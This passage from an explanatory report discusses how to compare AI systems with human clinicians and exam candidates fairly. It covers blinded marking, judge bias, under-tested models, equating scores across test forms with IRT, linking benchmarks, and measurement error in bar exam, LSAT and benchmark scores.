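Clinicians and Doctor-R1 tied, each succeeding with 128 of the 300 patients, but only 63 of those patients were the same. If their successes were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of about 55 (128 × 128/300), so knowing that one side succeeded tells us little about whether the other did. In the 65 cases where only the clinician succeeded, Doctor-R1 used 89.4% of its turns for reassurance or instructions and 0.8% to ask about concerns. Extra turns helped little in these cases because the model used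 them to give advice.

### Who marks the answers

In MedConceal, the score for the first task also depends on who writes up the conversation. Afterwards, each clinician or model lists the concerns they found. Precision (*P*) is the share of listed concerns that are real, and recall (*R*) is the share of real concerns that are listed. The usual combined score, F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

When the marking covered only the general type of concern, the clinicians' own lists had a precision of 0.791, a recall of 0.451 and an F1 of 0.574. Han and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new lists from the same conversations. Precision fell to 0.581, recall rose to 0.744, and F1 rose to 0.652. In the eight-turn setting, Claude's own conversations and lists had an F1 of 0.619. The clinicians therefore scored lower than Claude with their own lists, but higher when Claude wrote the lists for them.

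Markers can also introduce bias. If they know which answers came from the AI, they may mark them more harshly because they distrust it, or more generously because the answers are better than they expected, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict. The people who marked GPT-4's bar exam essays knew which ones it had written. The standard remedy is blinded marking, in which markers don't know the source of each answer. Researchers remove names, put all the answers in the same format, shuffle them and have at least two people mark each one independently.

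Markers can sometimes tell AI answers from human ones even after names are removed. When drawing out concerns, Claude wrote about 68 words a turn and clinicians about 24, so a marker could often guess the source from length. Researchers can limit this by setting a maximum length or by marking only a short final answer, such as a diagnosis. They can also ask markers to guess the source of each answer. If there are equal numbers of human and AI answers, markers who guess right much more than half the time aren't blind to the source.

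A language model used as a marker may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. In the 2025 Microsoft study, o3 marked the diagnoses, including those from the system that ran on o3. It compared each with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counted as correct and meant that the patient's treatment would be largely unchanged.

To check the marking, physicians at Microsoft marked 56 diagnoses by the AI and 56 by humans. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two markers agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans'.

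The lower figure for the AI may come mostly from its high score rather than from bias. Two markers who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 68% if they each pass 20%. A few disagreements therefore reduce kappa a lot when most answers pass. The physicians and o3 disagreed on only five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought o3 had been too strict. Favouritism by the marker therefore can't account for much of the AI's lead, though using physicians from outside the company would have made the check more convincing.

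### When researchers under-test the AI

Many of the conditions in Microsoft's study favoured the AI. Academic papers often put the AI at a disadvantage by testing an old or weak model, or a good model with poor settings. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, call this the publication elicitation gap. They distinguish temporal lag, where newer models have overtaken the one in the paper; tier lag, where the same company had a stronger version available; and configuration underspecification, where the paper leaves out settings such as tools, prompts or whether the model could reason before answering.

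They searched for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026, found 112,303 candidates, and kept the 18,574 that evaluated a model. To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. For the 12,668 papers they could place on this index, the median gap between the tested model and the best one publicly available at the time of testing was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4.07 points a year.

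The size of this gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts Gringras and Salahshoor examined gave the date of testing, and they had to estimate it for the rest. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than the rest in other ways, so neither figure is obviously right for the whole literature. By either figure, papers tested models that were behind the best available.

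An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether it was on. A reader who sees "AI fails at diagnosis" may be unable to tell that the study tested a cheap model with its reasoning switched off.

As Gringras and Salahshoor point out, the audit doesn't show that a better model would change the papers' findings. A model that is stronger in general may not do better on a particular test. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support in Multidisciplinary Breast Cancer*, GPT-4o mini averaged 3 points on diagnosis and treatment questions, while the larger GPT-4o averaged 2.92 and senior physicians 2.81. None of the differences between models and physicians was statistically significant.

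Under-testing the AI favours people, so it weakens a claim that AI falls short much more than a claim that AI has caught up. For example, the emergency-diagnosis study from April 2026 used OpenAI's o1, which came out in 2024, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). If o1 outperformed the physicians in a fair comparison, that result holds even though better models exist. A loss would have been poor evidence about the models available when the study appeared.

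### Two fair comparisons

Researchers can reasonably set the conditions in two ways. They can give both sides the same information, tools, time and number of attempts, which compares their abilities. Or they can let each side work as it normally would, which compares their performance in use. In a medical test, for example, physicians would then have their references and colleagues, and the AI would have its best prompts, search tools and repeated runs. Researchers should also report what each side costs and how long it takes.

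Microsoft's 22% is closer to the human side of the first comparison, and its 36% is closer to the second. But the 36% comes from generalists working alone on cases that would usually go to specialists or a team, as 박 notes. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with a hospital-like team. The individual is the right comparison for a clinic with one generalist and no specialist nearby. A large hospital deciding whether the AI could replace a case conference would need to test it against the conference.

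Normal working conditions also change. Nori and colleagues include language models among the resources that physicians can use in practice. Once most physicians use them, a comparison under normal conditions will compare an AI working alone with a physician using one, and will no longer measure what physicians can do without AI.

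## When can scores from different test forms be compared?

Researchers often test an AI on one form of an exam and take the human scores from another. Examiners keep current questions secret, so the AI gets an old or practice form, while the published human averages come from people taking the real exam. If one form is harder, raw scores can rank the AI and the people in the wrong order. Suppose comparable groups of people average 70% on an easy form and 60% on a hard one, with a similar spread. A score of 80% on the easy form is 10 points above average, and 75% on the hard form is 15 points above, so 75% is the better performance.

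GPT-4's multiple-choice score on the bar exam depended on a conversion between test forms. To replicate the score, Martínez multiplied the number of correct answers by 190/200 and looked up the result in a chart based on official data. By his figures, each percentage point of correct answers added about 1.6 points to the scaled score. If the released questions were three percentage points easier than the form behind the chart, GPT-4's scaled score should have been about 153 instead of 158, which would lower it from the 79th percentile of first-time test takers to about the 70th.

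Ranking each candidate against others who took the same form doesn't make results comparable across forms, because one sitting may attract stronger candidates than another, as the July bar exam does.

### Separating hard forms from weak candidates

When the average score on a 40-item test rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, the new form may be easier or the new candidates may be better. Equating has to separate these two explanations, which requires suitable data.

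In a single-group design, the same people take both forms. If they average 72 on Form 1 and 77 on Form 2, Form 2 is about five points easier. People may be tired by the later form or may have improved with practice, so half of them usually take the forms in the opposite order. This design doubles the testing time, which few exam boards can ask of candidates.

In a random-groups design, each person takes one form. Staff hand out the forms alternately, so the two groups are about equally able. Any large difference between the groups' average scores then comes from the forms. This design needs more people than the single-group design, because nobody serves as their own comparison.

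If examiners can use only one form on each date, they rely on anchor items, which appear on both forms. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives an example with 20 anchor items. Group A averages 72 on Form 1 and gets 65% of the anchor items right, while Group B averages 77 on Form 2 and gets 75% right. Group B does 10 percentage points better on the anchor items but scores only five points higher on its form, so Form 2 looks about five points harder.

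Kolen warns that this reasoning is too simple. He later supposes that a standard statistical method, which estimates full scores from anchor scores, puts Group B's advantage at only four points on either form. Form 2 would then be one point easier. Both calculations use the same averages and differ only in their assumption about how the anchor relates to the rest of the test.

The anchor therefore needs to be a miniature version of the whole test. The usual advice is to use at least 20 items or 20% of the test (Moses, 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*). Kolen shows that an anchor with the wrong mix of content can make equally able groups look different. In his example, one group gets 70% of Type I items and 80% of Type II items right, and the other group does the reverse. Both groups average 75% on a test with equal numbers of each type, but they average 72.5% and 77.5% on an anchor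 with three-quarters Type I items.

An AI that recalls rules much better than it applies them could gain or lose in this way, depending on the anchor items. Its score would also overstate its ability if its training data included those items.

### Converting the score

Suppose the invented licensing exam now has two forms, X and Y, and randomly equivalent groups of people take them. The average score is 62 on X, with a standard deviation of 10, and 66 on Y, with a standard deviation of 9. An AI scores 80 on X, but examiners set the human benchmark of 81 on Y.

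Linear equating matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the mean. A score *x* on form X becomes

*y* = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(*x* − μ_X),

where μ is a form's mean and σ is its standard deviation. The AI's 80 becomes 66 + (9/10)(80 − 62) = 82.2. It therefore passes the benchmark of 81, although its raw score looks lower. A simpler method, mean equating, just adds the four-point difference between the averages and gives 84. That would be right if the forms differed by four points at every level, but the smaller spread on Y suggests that the gap narrows towards the top.

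Equipercentile equating matches scores with the same percentile rank, without assuming that a straight line connects the two forms. The formula is *y* = *G*⁻¹(*F*(*x*)), where *F*(*x*) is the share of people at or below *x* on form X, and *G*⁻¹ gives the score on form Y with the same share at or below it. Kolen illustrates the method with two 40-item forms of the ACT Mathematics test, a US college admissions test, and more than 3,000 candidates. A score of 20 on Form 2 was just below the 50th percentile and matched about 17 on Form 1. A score of 25, at about the 70th percentile, matched about 23, so the gap between the forms shrank from about three points to about two.

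Linear and equipercentile equating give the same answer if the two distributions have the same shape. On the ACT forms, they agreed closely in the middle and diverged at the extremes. This is a problem for AI comparisons because a strong model's score is often near the top, where few people score. If scores on form X follow a bell curve, only two or three people in a thousand get more than 90. A conversion for an AI that scored 95 would depend on a handful of people, or on a curve that statisticians had extended beyond those people's scores. Linear equating can also produce impossible scores, since it converts a perfect 100 on X to 100.2 on Y, which is above the maximum.

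Sampling error also grows towards the top of the score range. For linear equating with random groups and bell-shaped scores, the standard error of a converted score is roughly σ_Y√((1/*n*_X + 1/*n*_Y)(1 + *z*²/2)), where *n* is the number of people who took each form and *z* is the score's distance from the mean of X in standard deviations. With 200 people on each form, the standard error is 0.9 points at the mean and 1.5 points at the AI's score of 80. The 95% interval for the AI's converted score runs from 79.3 to 85.1, so the AI may not have reached 81. With 2,000 people on each form, the interval is 81.3 to 83.1, and the pass is fairly safe. These intervals cover only the uncertainty in the conversion, not the luck in the AI's own score.

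### Item response theory

The methods above work with total scores. Item response theory, or IRT, works with individual items. Its two-parameter model gives the chance that a person with ability θ answers an item correctly:

*P*(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination *a* controls how steeply the chance rises around that point. For someone whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, the chance is 73% if *a* is 1 and 88% if *a* is 2.

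The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Analysts can replace θ with *A*θ + *B*, *b* with *Ab* + *B*, and *a* with *a*/*A*, and every predicted probability stays the same. When they fit the model separately to two groups, they usually set each group's average ability to zero, so a score of 1 can mean a different ability in each group. Analysts can use anchor items to convert one scale to the other because the items' difficulty should be the same for both groups.

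Suppose the anchor difficulties average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1 on the old scale, and −0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the new one. Then *A* = 1/0.8 = 1.25 and *B* = 0.1 − 1.25 × (−0.4) = 0.6. An ability of 1 on the new scale becomes 1.85 on the old one. Analysts can also fit a single model to both groups, which puts all the items on one scale from the start.

Once the items are on a common scale, analysts can convert a total score on form X to a score on form Y. They find the ability at which the expected number of correct answers on form X equals the score, then add up the probabilities of answering each item on form Y correctly at that ability. This works only if the model fits and a single ability explains the answers well enough.

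IRT ability estimates are also imprecise for very high scorers. The information an item provides about ability is proportional to *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is largest when *P*, the chance of success, is 50%. On a test of 100 similar items with *a* = 1, the standard error of an ability estimate is 0.2 for a test taker who gets half of them right and 0.46 for one who gets 95% right. A perfect score has no finite ability estimate without further assumptions, because a higher ability always makes that score more likely.

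### What makes scores interchangeable

A formula will convert scores between almost any two tests, including a maths test and a spelling test. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, set out five requirements for calling the result equating:

- Same construct: both forms measure the same ability.
- Equal reliability: both forms measure it equally consistently.
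- Symmetry: converting a score from X to Y and back again returns the original score.
- Equity: test takers at any given ability have no reason to prefer one form to the other.
- Population invariance: the conversion is the same whichever group of people supplied the data.

*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* notes that other writers credit all of these except equal reliability to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who wrote about them in 1980. Moses draws on the same tradition, including Kolen and Brennan's textbook, and adds that both forms need to be given under the same conditions and that reliability should be high as well as equal.

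Equity requires the forms to be equally reliable. If they aren't, a weak candidate should prefer the less reliable form, because they are more likely to pass it by luck, and a strong candidate should prefer the more reliable one. Lord argued that equity can hold exactly only if the forms are so alike that they don't need equating. Moses therefore treats the requirements as aims that real forms meet only approximately.

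Prediction fails the symmetry requirement. If the same people have taken both forms, a regression gives the best guess of someone's score on Y from their score on X. Its slope is the slope of the linear conversion times the correlation between the forms. With a correlation of 0.8, the AI's 80 on X predicts 66 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 18 = 79.0 on Y. Predicting back from 79.0 gives 73.5 on X instead of 80.

| Method | The AI's 80 on X, as a score on Y | Reaches 81? |
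|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 80 | No |
| Mean equating | 84 | Yes |
| Linear equating | 82.2 | Yes |
| Prediction (correlation 0.8) | 79.0 | No |

The prediction is lower because people with very high scores have usually had some good luck, which they can't expect to repeat. The prediction is sensible for someone drawn at random from the human group. An AI doesn't come from that group, so there is no clear reason to adjust its score towards the human average.

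Concordance is another weaker form of linking. It matches the score distributions of two tests that differ in content, such as the ACT and the SAT. The resulting table shows which scores rank equally high in a particular group, but the scores aren't interchangeable. Moses cites Dorans's argument that testers should publish such tables only if the tests correlate at 0.866 or more. At that level, knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other.

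The NextGen exam, which replaces the Uniform Bar Exam, needed a concordance to match its scores to those on the old exam. NCBE (2025), which writes both exams, recommended a passing score between 610 and 620 on the new 500-to-750 scale and aligned this range with 260 to 270 on the old scale. To connect the exams, it gave a two-day prototype to people from 32 jurisdictions who had taken the bar exam in July 2024, as The Bar Examiner describes.

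Adding the same 350 points to GPT-4's 298 would give 648, but this wouldn't be a NextGen score. The recommendation applies to pass marks, and results from people who took both exams can't show how GPT-4 would have performed on the new kinds of question.

### Using a human conversion for an AI

Population invariance often holds well enough across different groups of people. Kolen cites two 1986 studies that found similar conversions between forms of the same test across a wide range of groups. But Moses warns that some of the most serious problems arise when testers build a conversion on one group and apply it to other groups or testing conditions. He is writing about people, and an AI differs from the people in the equating sample far more than those people differ from each other.

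In the worked example, form X is harder for people than form Y. Suppose this is because X has more questions on obscure rules, which people forget and the AI remembers. The forms might then be equally hard for the AI, and it might score 80 on both. The human conversion would still raise its 80 on X to 82.2 to adjust for a difficulty that affected only people, and a score just below the benchmark would become a pass. The error could also go the other way if X were easy for people and hard for the AI.

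Dorans and Holland proposed a measure of how much a conversion varies between groups. At each score, it squares the difference between each group's conversion and the overall one, weights it by the group's share of test takers, sums the results, takes the square root and divides by the standard deviation of Y. If AIs made up one in a thousand test takers and their conversion differed from the overall one by 2.2 points, they would contribute less than 0.01 to this measure. Moses reports that Kolen and Brennan prefer to compare the groups' conversions directly because an overall measure can hide such differences. A common rule of thumb is that a difference of half a raw-score point matters because it can change a rounded score, and 2.2 points is more than four times that.

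The easiest solution is to give the AI form Y, which removes the need for a conversion. If Y is secret, researchers can give several models both forms from other pairs in the same exam and check whether the human conversions predict the models' scores. This single-group design suits AI because a model that starts each form in a fresh session doesn't get tired or remember the previous form. If the predictions are wrong, researchers can look for items whose relative difficulty differs between AI and people.

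### Essays with no scale of their own

Only the multiple-choice half of the bar exam has an anchor. It includes repeated items that form a miniature test, and the examiners equate it with IRT, according to the State Bar of California's *Scaling Explained*. The essay half has no repeated items because there are only a few questions and candidates would remember them. The Bar Examiner reports that average raw essay marks tend to be the same in February and July even though February candidates are weaker, evidently because markers judge each essay partly against the others they are marking.

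Examiners therefore rescale the essay marks in each jurisdiction to have the same mean and standard deviation as its candidates' multiple-choice scores. In an example from The Bar Examiner, raw essay totals average 40 with a standard deviation of 5.2, and multiple-choice scores average 140 with a standard deviation of 15. A candidate with 29 raw points is 2.1 standard deviations below average, so their scaled essay score is 140 − 2.1 × 15, or about 108. The Bar Examiner also notes that generous marking doesn't raise the scaled average. If candidates average 142 on multiple choice, their essay average is scaled to 142 whether it was 50% or 70% of the available points.

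This is reasonable for a group of people who took both halves, because their scores on the two are strongly related. But a scaled essay score describes a candidate's position within one cohort, and GPT-4 didn't belong to any cohort. Katz and colleagues gave its written answers an average mark of 4.2 out of 6. Suppose that a cohort's essay marks have a standard deviation of 0.6 and its multiple-choice scores are as in the example above. A mark of 4.2 then converts to 147.5 if the cohort's average essay mark is 3.9, but to 132.5 if the average is 4.5. The reported score of 140 therefore depends on a conversion based on people whose essays were marked separately from GPT-4's.

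To get a comparable score, examiners would have to mix the AI's essays with a real cohort's without telling the markers. They would then convert the AI's marks using that cohort's mean and standard deviation, calculated without the AI. Its score would then at least reflect the same questions, markers and competition as everyone else's.

### Linking AI benchmarks

AI researchers have a similar problem with benchmarks. One model may have 90% on an old benchmark and another 40% on a much harder one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put both on one scale with a formula that closely resembles the two-parameter IRT model:

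score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) keeps the score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The main change from IRT is that a whole benchmark replaces a single test item, because many developers publish only total scores.

The data contained 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark combinations were missing. Models tested on several benchmarks link them, much as people who take two forms link those forms in a single-group design. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5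 is at 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

Like a human exam's scale, this one is least certain where there is little data. Most models did badly on the newest and hardest benchmarks, where the curve is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated those benchmarks' difficulty. They also acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Even so, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

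Using whole benchmarks also means that splitting one into two similar halves doubles its weight, even though no model has answered a new question. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, address this with a dataset of 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations, drawn from developers' own reports. They fit a similar curve, Φ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then compare the benchmarks' written descriptions and give less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions closely resemble many others. Two identical benchmarks that resemble no others each get half the usual weight.

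Lin and Lin tested the weighting by adding copies of benchmarks that were already in the data. The copies moved models an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights and 0.63 with the new weights, so the method makes rankings harder to distort with duplicates. There is little sign that the weighting makes rankings more accurate, because it made almost no difference to how well the scale predicted rankings on benchmarks left out of the calculation. Using the full pool of benchmarks instead of ten selected ones did improve predictions, raising the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.80 to 0.84 in the stricter of two comparisons.

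Neither scale includes people. Lin and Lin set zero at the average of the models in their data, and Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande. A human score can be converted to a capability with the formula *C* = *D* + ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/α, where *s* is the share of questions that people get right. But different benchmarks may give people different capabilities, because the difficulties describe what is hard for models. Suppose that people score 88% on a visual benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and 50% on a benchmark of specialist knowledge with a difficulty of 1, both with a slope of 1. Human capability would be 4.5 on the first, far above GPT-5, and 1 on the second, below GPT-4. The two human scores may also come from different groups, such as crowd workers and specialists.

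Ho and colleagues connect their scale to people indirectly. Other researchers have measured models by how long people take to do the software tasks that the models can complete, and capability on Ho and colleagues' scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that time. This measure shows how long the tasks take people, but it doesn't show how capable those people are. Someone who needs three hours for a task may do it perfectly, while a model at the corresponding level succeeds only some of the time.

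To put people on the same scale as models, researchers would have to give a defined group of people items from several linked benchmarks and record every answer. They would also need the models' answers to the same items. To serve as anchors, enough of those items would have to be about equally hard, relative to the rest, for people and models. A human average on a single benchmark can't provide this link, however many models have taken the same test.

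## How much would the score change on another form or another run?

Equating corrects for one form being harder than another, but a test taker may still do better on one of them by luck. Traub and Rowley (1991) describe 199 eighth-grade pupils who took two maths tests designed to be equally difficult. Most got similar scores on both, but a few did much better on the second. You couldn't tell which pupils those were from only one score each. Similarly, if an AI has taken one form once, you can't tell from that score whether it would do much better or worse on another.

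### What more runs can and can't fix

An AI's score can change with the choice of items, the difficulty of the form, the model's randomness between runs and, on written work, the marker. A model also tends to get items that share a passage right or wrong together, because if it misreads the passage it may lose several marks at once.

Running the model again averages out only its own randomness, since the questions, their difficulty and the shared passages stay the same. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the variance of an average score, which is the square of its standard error, as

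(μ − μ² − σ²)/(*nk*) + σ²/*n*.

Here *n* is the number of items, *k* is the number of runs per item, μ is the model's average chance of a correct answer, and σ is the standard deviation of that chance between items. The term with *k* comes from randomness between runs, and enough runs will shrink it to almost zero. The term σ²/*n* comes from the choice of items, and only more items will shrink it.

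On the invented licensing exam, the AI got 68 of 100 items right. Suppose σ is 0.3, so some items are much harder for the model than others.

| Items | Runs per item | Answers to pay for | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.3 |

Even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 3.0 points. Running 400 different items once each gives a smaller error at a small fraction of the cost of 100 runs. But new exam items are scarce and new runs are cheap, so researchers tend to add runs.

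Researchers can't separate the two kinds of luck this way when they test people. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, so a second attempt at the same question isn't independent of the first.

### These questions, or questions like them?

Whether the choice of items matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), guidance published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the items on the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of questions they represent. The model's randomness adds uncertainty to both, but the choice of items adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy. A claim that AI matches people is nearly always about generalized accuracy, since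 hardly anyone cares about 200 particular questions.

A model can have a certain lead on one benchmark without being clearly better on similar items. Suppose that models A and B take a 200-item benchmark and each gives the same answers on every run. A gets 160 right and B gets 150, so A's five-point lead on this benchmark has no uncertainty. If only A got 30 of the items right and only B got 20 others right, the standard error of the difference on similar items is 3.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +12. B might well score higher than A on another 200 items.

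Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also reports that the usual standard error gives confidence intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The usual intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, but evaluators can narrow them by running each question several times.

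Generalized linear mixed models give even narrower intervals in the guidance. In a simple version, which closely resembles IRT, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are random draws from a bell curve. Fitting the answers of all 22 AI models together gives a better estimate of how much the questions vary in difficulty. This method requires extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

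### GPT-4's bar exam score again

Martínez's replication of GPT-4's multiple-choice score found an average of 75.6%, with a 95% interval from 74.7% to 76.4%. Its 50 trials of 200 questions produced 10,000 answers. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.756 × 0.244/10,000), or 0.43 points, and the interval would be almost exactly the one he reports. His intervals for the two other prompts, with five trials each, also have the width that 1,000 independent answers per prompt would give.

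But there were only about 200 distinct questions. Martínez gives no interval for a new form, but we can use the formula above to set a rough upper limit on its width. If GPT-4 gave the same answer to each question every time, we would learn no more about a new form from 50 trials than from one. The standard error would then be √(0.756 × 0.244/200), or 3.0 points. The interval would be about ±6 points, from 70% to 82%, which is seven times as wide as the reported interval.

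The true figure is probably smaller. If half of the variance in single answers came from randomness between runs, averaging over the 50 trials would have removed nearly all of that half, leaving about ±4 points. Examiners also give each subject a planned share of the questions, so real forms differ less than random samples do. Equating would remove any part of the difference between forms that affected people and GPT-4 alike.

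Even so, a change at the upper limit of six percentage points could shift GPT-4's percentile substantially. By Martínez's conversion, six percentage points equal about 9.5 scaled points. Lowering GPT-4's score of 158 by that much would put it at about the 61st percentile of first-time test takers, and raising it by that much would put it at about the 91st.

The replication isn't at fault here, because Martínez wanted to know whether he could reproduce the original score with the official questions, and the choice of questions doesn't matter for that. His interval may even be a little too wide for that purpose, since repeated answers to the same question vary less than answers to different questions. But it would be wrong to read "74.7% to 76.4%" as a forecast for next year's exam.

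### The standard error of measurement

Exam boards have the same problem with human candidates, most of whom sit one form once. Their usual solution is the standard error of measurement, the typical gap between a candidate's score and their long-run average. Lee and Harris give the traditional formula as

SEM = σ_X√(1 − *R*),

where σ_X is the standard deviation of candidates' scores and *R* is the test's reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, *R* is the correlation between the same people's scores on two parallel forms. LSAC's *The Law School Admission Test* describes a coefficient of 0.9 or higher as very reliable. (LSAC is the council that runs the LSAT, the US law school admission test.) With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the standard error of measurement is 3.2 points.

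An LSAT score, on a scale of 120 to 180, would change by about 2.6 points on another form or run, according to *LSAT Repeater Data*, an archived LSAC table. Law schools therefore receive each score with a band around it, which LawHub's *How Is the LSAT Scored?* describes as the range a candidate would probably score in on another attempt. Among people in the archived table who retook the test after scoring 152, 1,206 did better, 487 did worse and 175 got the same score. Most had presumably studied in between, which would explain some of the improvements but can't easily explain why a quarter of the group did worse.

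The meaning of *R* also depends on how the test was repeated. Lee and Harris distinguish giving people two forms from giving them the same form twice. Repeating the same form shows how much scores vary between occasions, although people may remember their answers. It doesn't show how much scores vary between forms, and neither does running an AI 50 times on one form.

Researchers need to estimate an AI's measurement error from the AI's own answers, rather than use the human standard error of measurement. The human figure is an average over all candidates, and Lee and Harris warn that the error varies along the score scale. For example, if items are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error on 100 of them is 5.0 points for someone who gets half right and 2.2 for someone who gets 95% right. The human figure also includes the effects of chance factors such as illness and hunger,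 while different chance factors affect a language model's score.

The average score of a large group is much steadier than one person's score because individual luck cancels out. But if everyone took the same form, the average still depends on which items were on that form.

### Adding markers to the calculation

The standard error of measurement combines all sources of error into one number. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates them into facets, such as items and markers. Researchers first run a generalizability study, in which, ideally, every test taker answers every item and every marker marks every answer. They then estimate how much variance each facet and each combination of facets contributes. In a decision study, they use those estimates to predict how precise the test would be with different numbers of items and markers.

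For a test with *n*ᵢ items and *n*ⱼ markers, the error variance in a comparison between test takers is

σ²(*si*)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(*sj*)/*n*ⱼ + σ²(*sij*)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ).

The letter *s* stands for the test taker, whether a person or an AI system. The component σ²(*si*) is large if different test takers find different items hard, and σ²(*sj*) is large if different markers favour different test takers. The component σ²(*sij*) covers the remaining variation. Lee and Harris call the error from these three components relative error. It leaves out the effects of items that are hard for everyone and markers who are harsh to everyone, because these affect all test takers equally and cancel out when test takers are compared. These effects do matter when a score is reported on its own, as in "the AI gets 80%", so they are included in the absolute error, which is larger.

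When an AI and people take the same form and have the same markers, their scores can therefore be compared more precisely than the absolute errors in those scores suggest. GPT-4's bar exam comparison didn't have this advantage.

Adding items also can't reduce σ²(*sj*)/*n*ⱼ, which doesn't depend on the number of items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this to benchmarks that use language models as judges. Suppose that, after adjusting for each judge's overall harshness, judges' average marks for a given system have a standard deviation of two points. With one judge, two systems have to differ by at least 1.96 × √(2 × 2²), or 5.5 points, for the difference to be statistically significant, even with a million items. With four judges, 2.8 points would be enough.

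How much the judges affect a score depends on the test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges rate 141 responses from four models on AILuminate, a benchmark for unsafe answers. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average rating, while differences between the responses within each hazard category accounted for 21%. Using three judges and three versions of the prompt, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five versions of the prompt and running everything eight times would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only about another 5%.

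MMLU is a large multiple-choice benchmark scored with an answer key, so it needs no judges. Messing found that differences between its questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times instead of asking more questions made the estimate 1.6 to 2.4 times less accurate than the best use of the same budget.

Wang does recommend averaging over repeated runs, but he estimates the difference between two models that answered the same questions, whereas Messing estimates an average score. When researchers compare two similar models question by question, most of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and randomness between runs often accounts for most of the remaining variation. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if researchers compare only their totals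 from single runs. If they compare the models problem by problem and average over many runs, two to four points are enough.

Researchers can compare an AI with people in the same way if they have the people's answers to each question. The gain will probably be smaller, since AI and people may not find the same questions hard. NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

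### Items that share a passage

The usual standard error treats each item as independent evidence, which is wrong for reading tests with several questions on each passage and for benchmarks that contain the same question in many languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly results on related items are correlated. Each passage counts as one observation if the results on its questions are perfectly correlated, and the usual standard error is right if they are uncorrelated.

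For groups of equal size *m*, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If the invented exam's 100 items come in 20 groups of five and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and the standard error rises from 4.7 to 6.3 points. The 100 items then give only about as much precision as 56 independent ones.

### A perfect LSAT score

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports the first documented case of a language model answering every question correctly on an officially released LSAT. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking got all 77 questions right on the April 2025 form. With the same plain prompt, it got 97.2% right on 1,037 questions from ten other forms, missing 29, or just over two per 77 questions.

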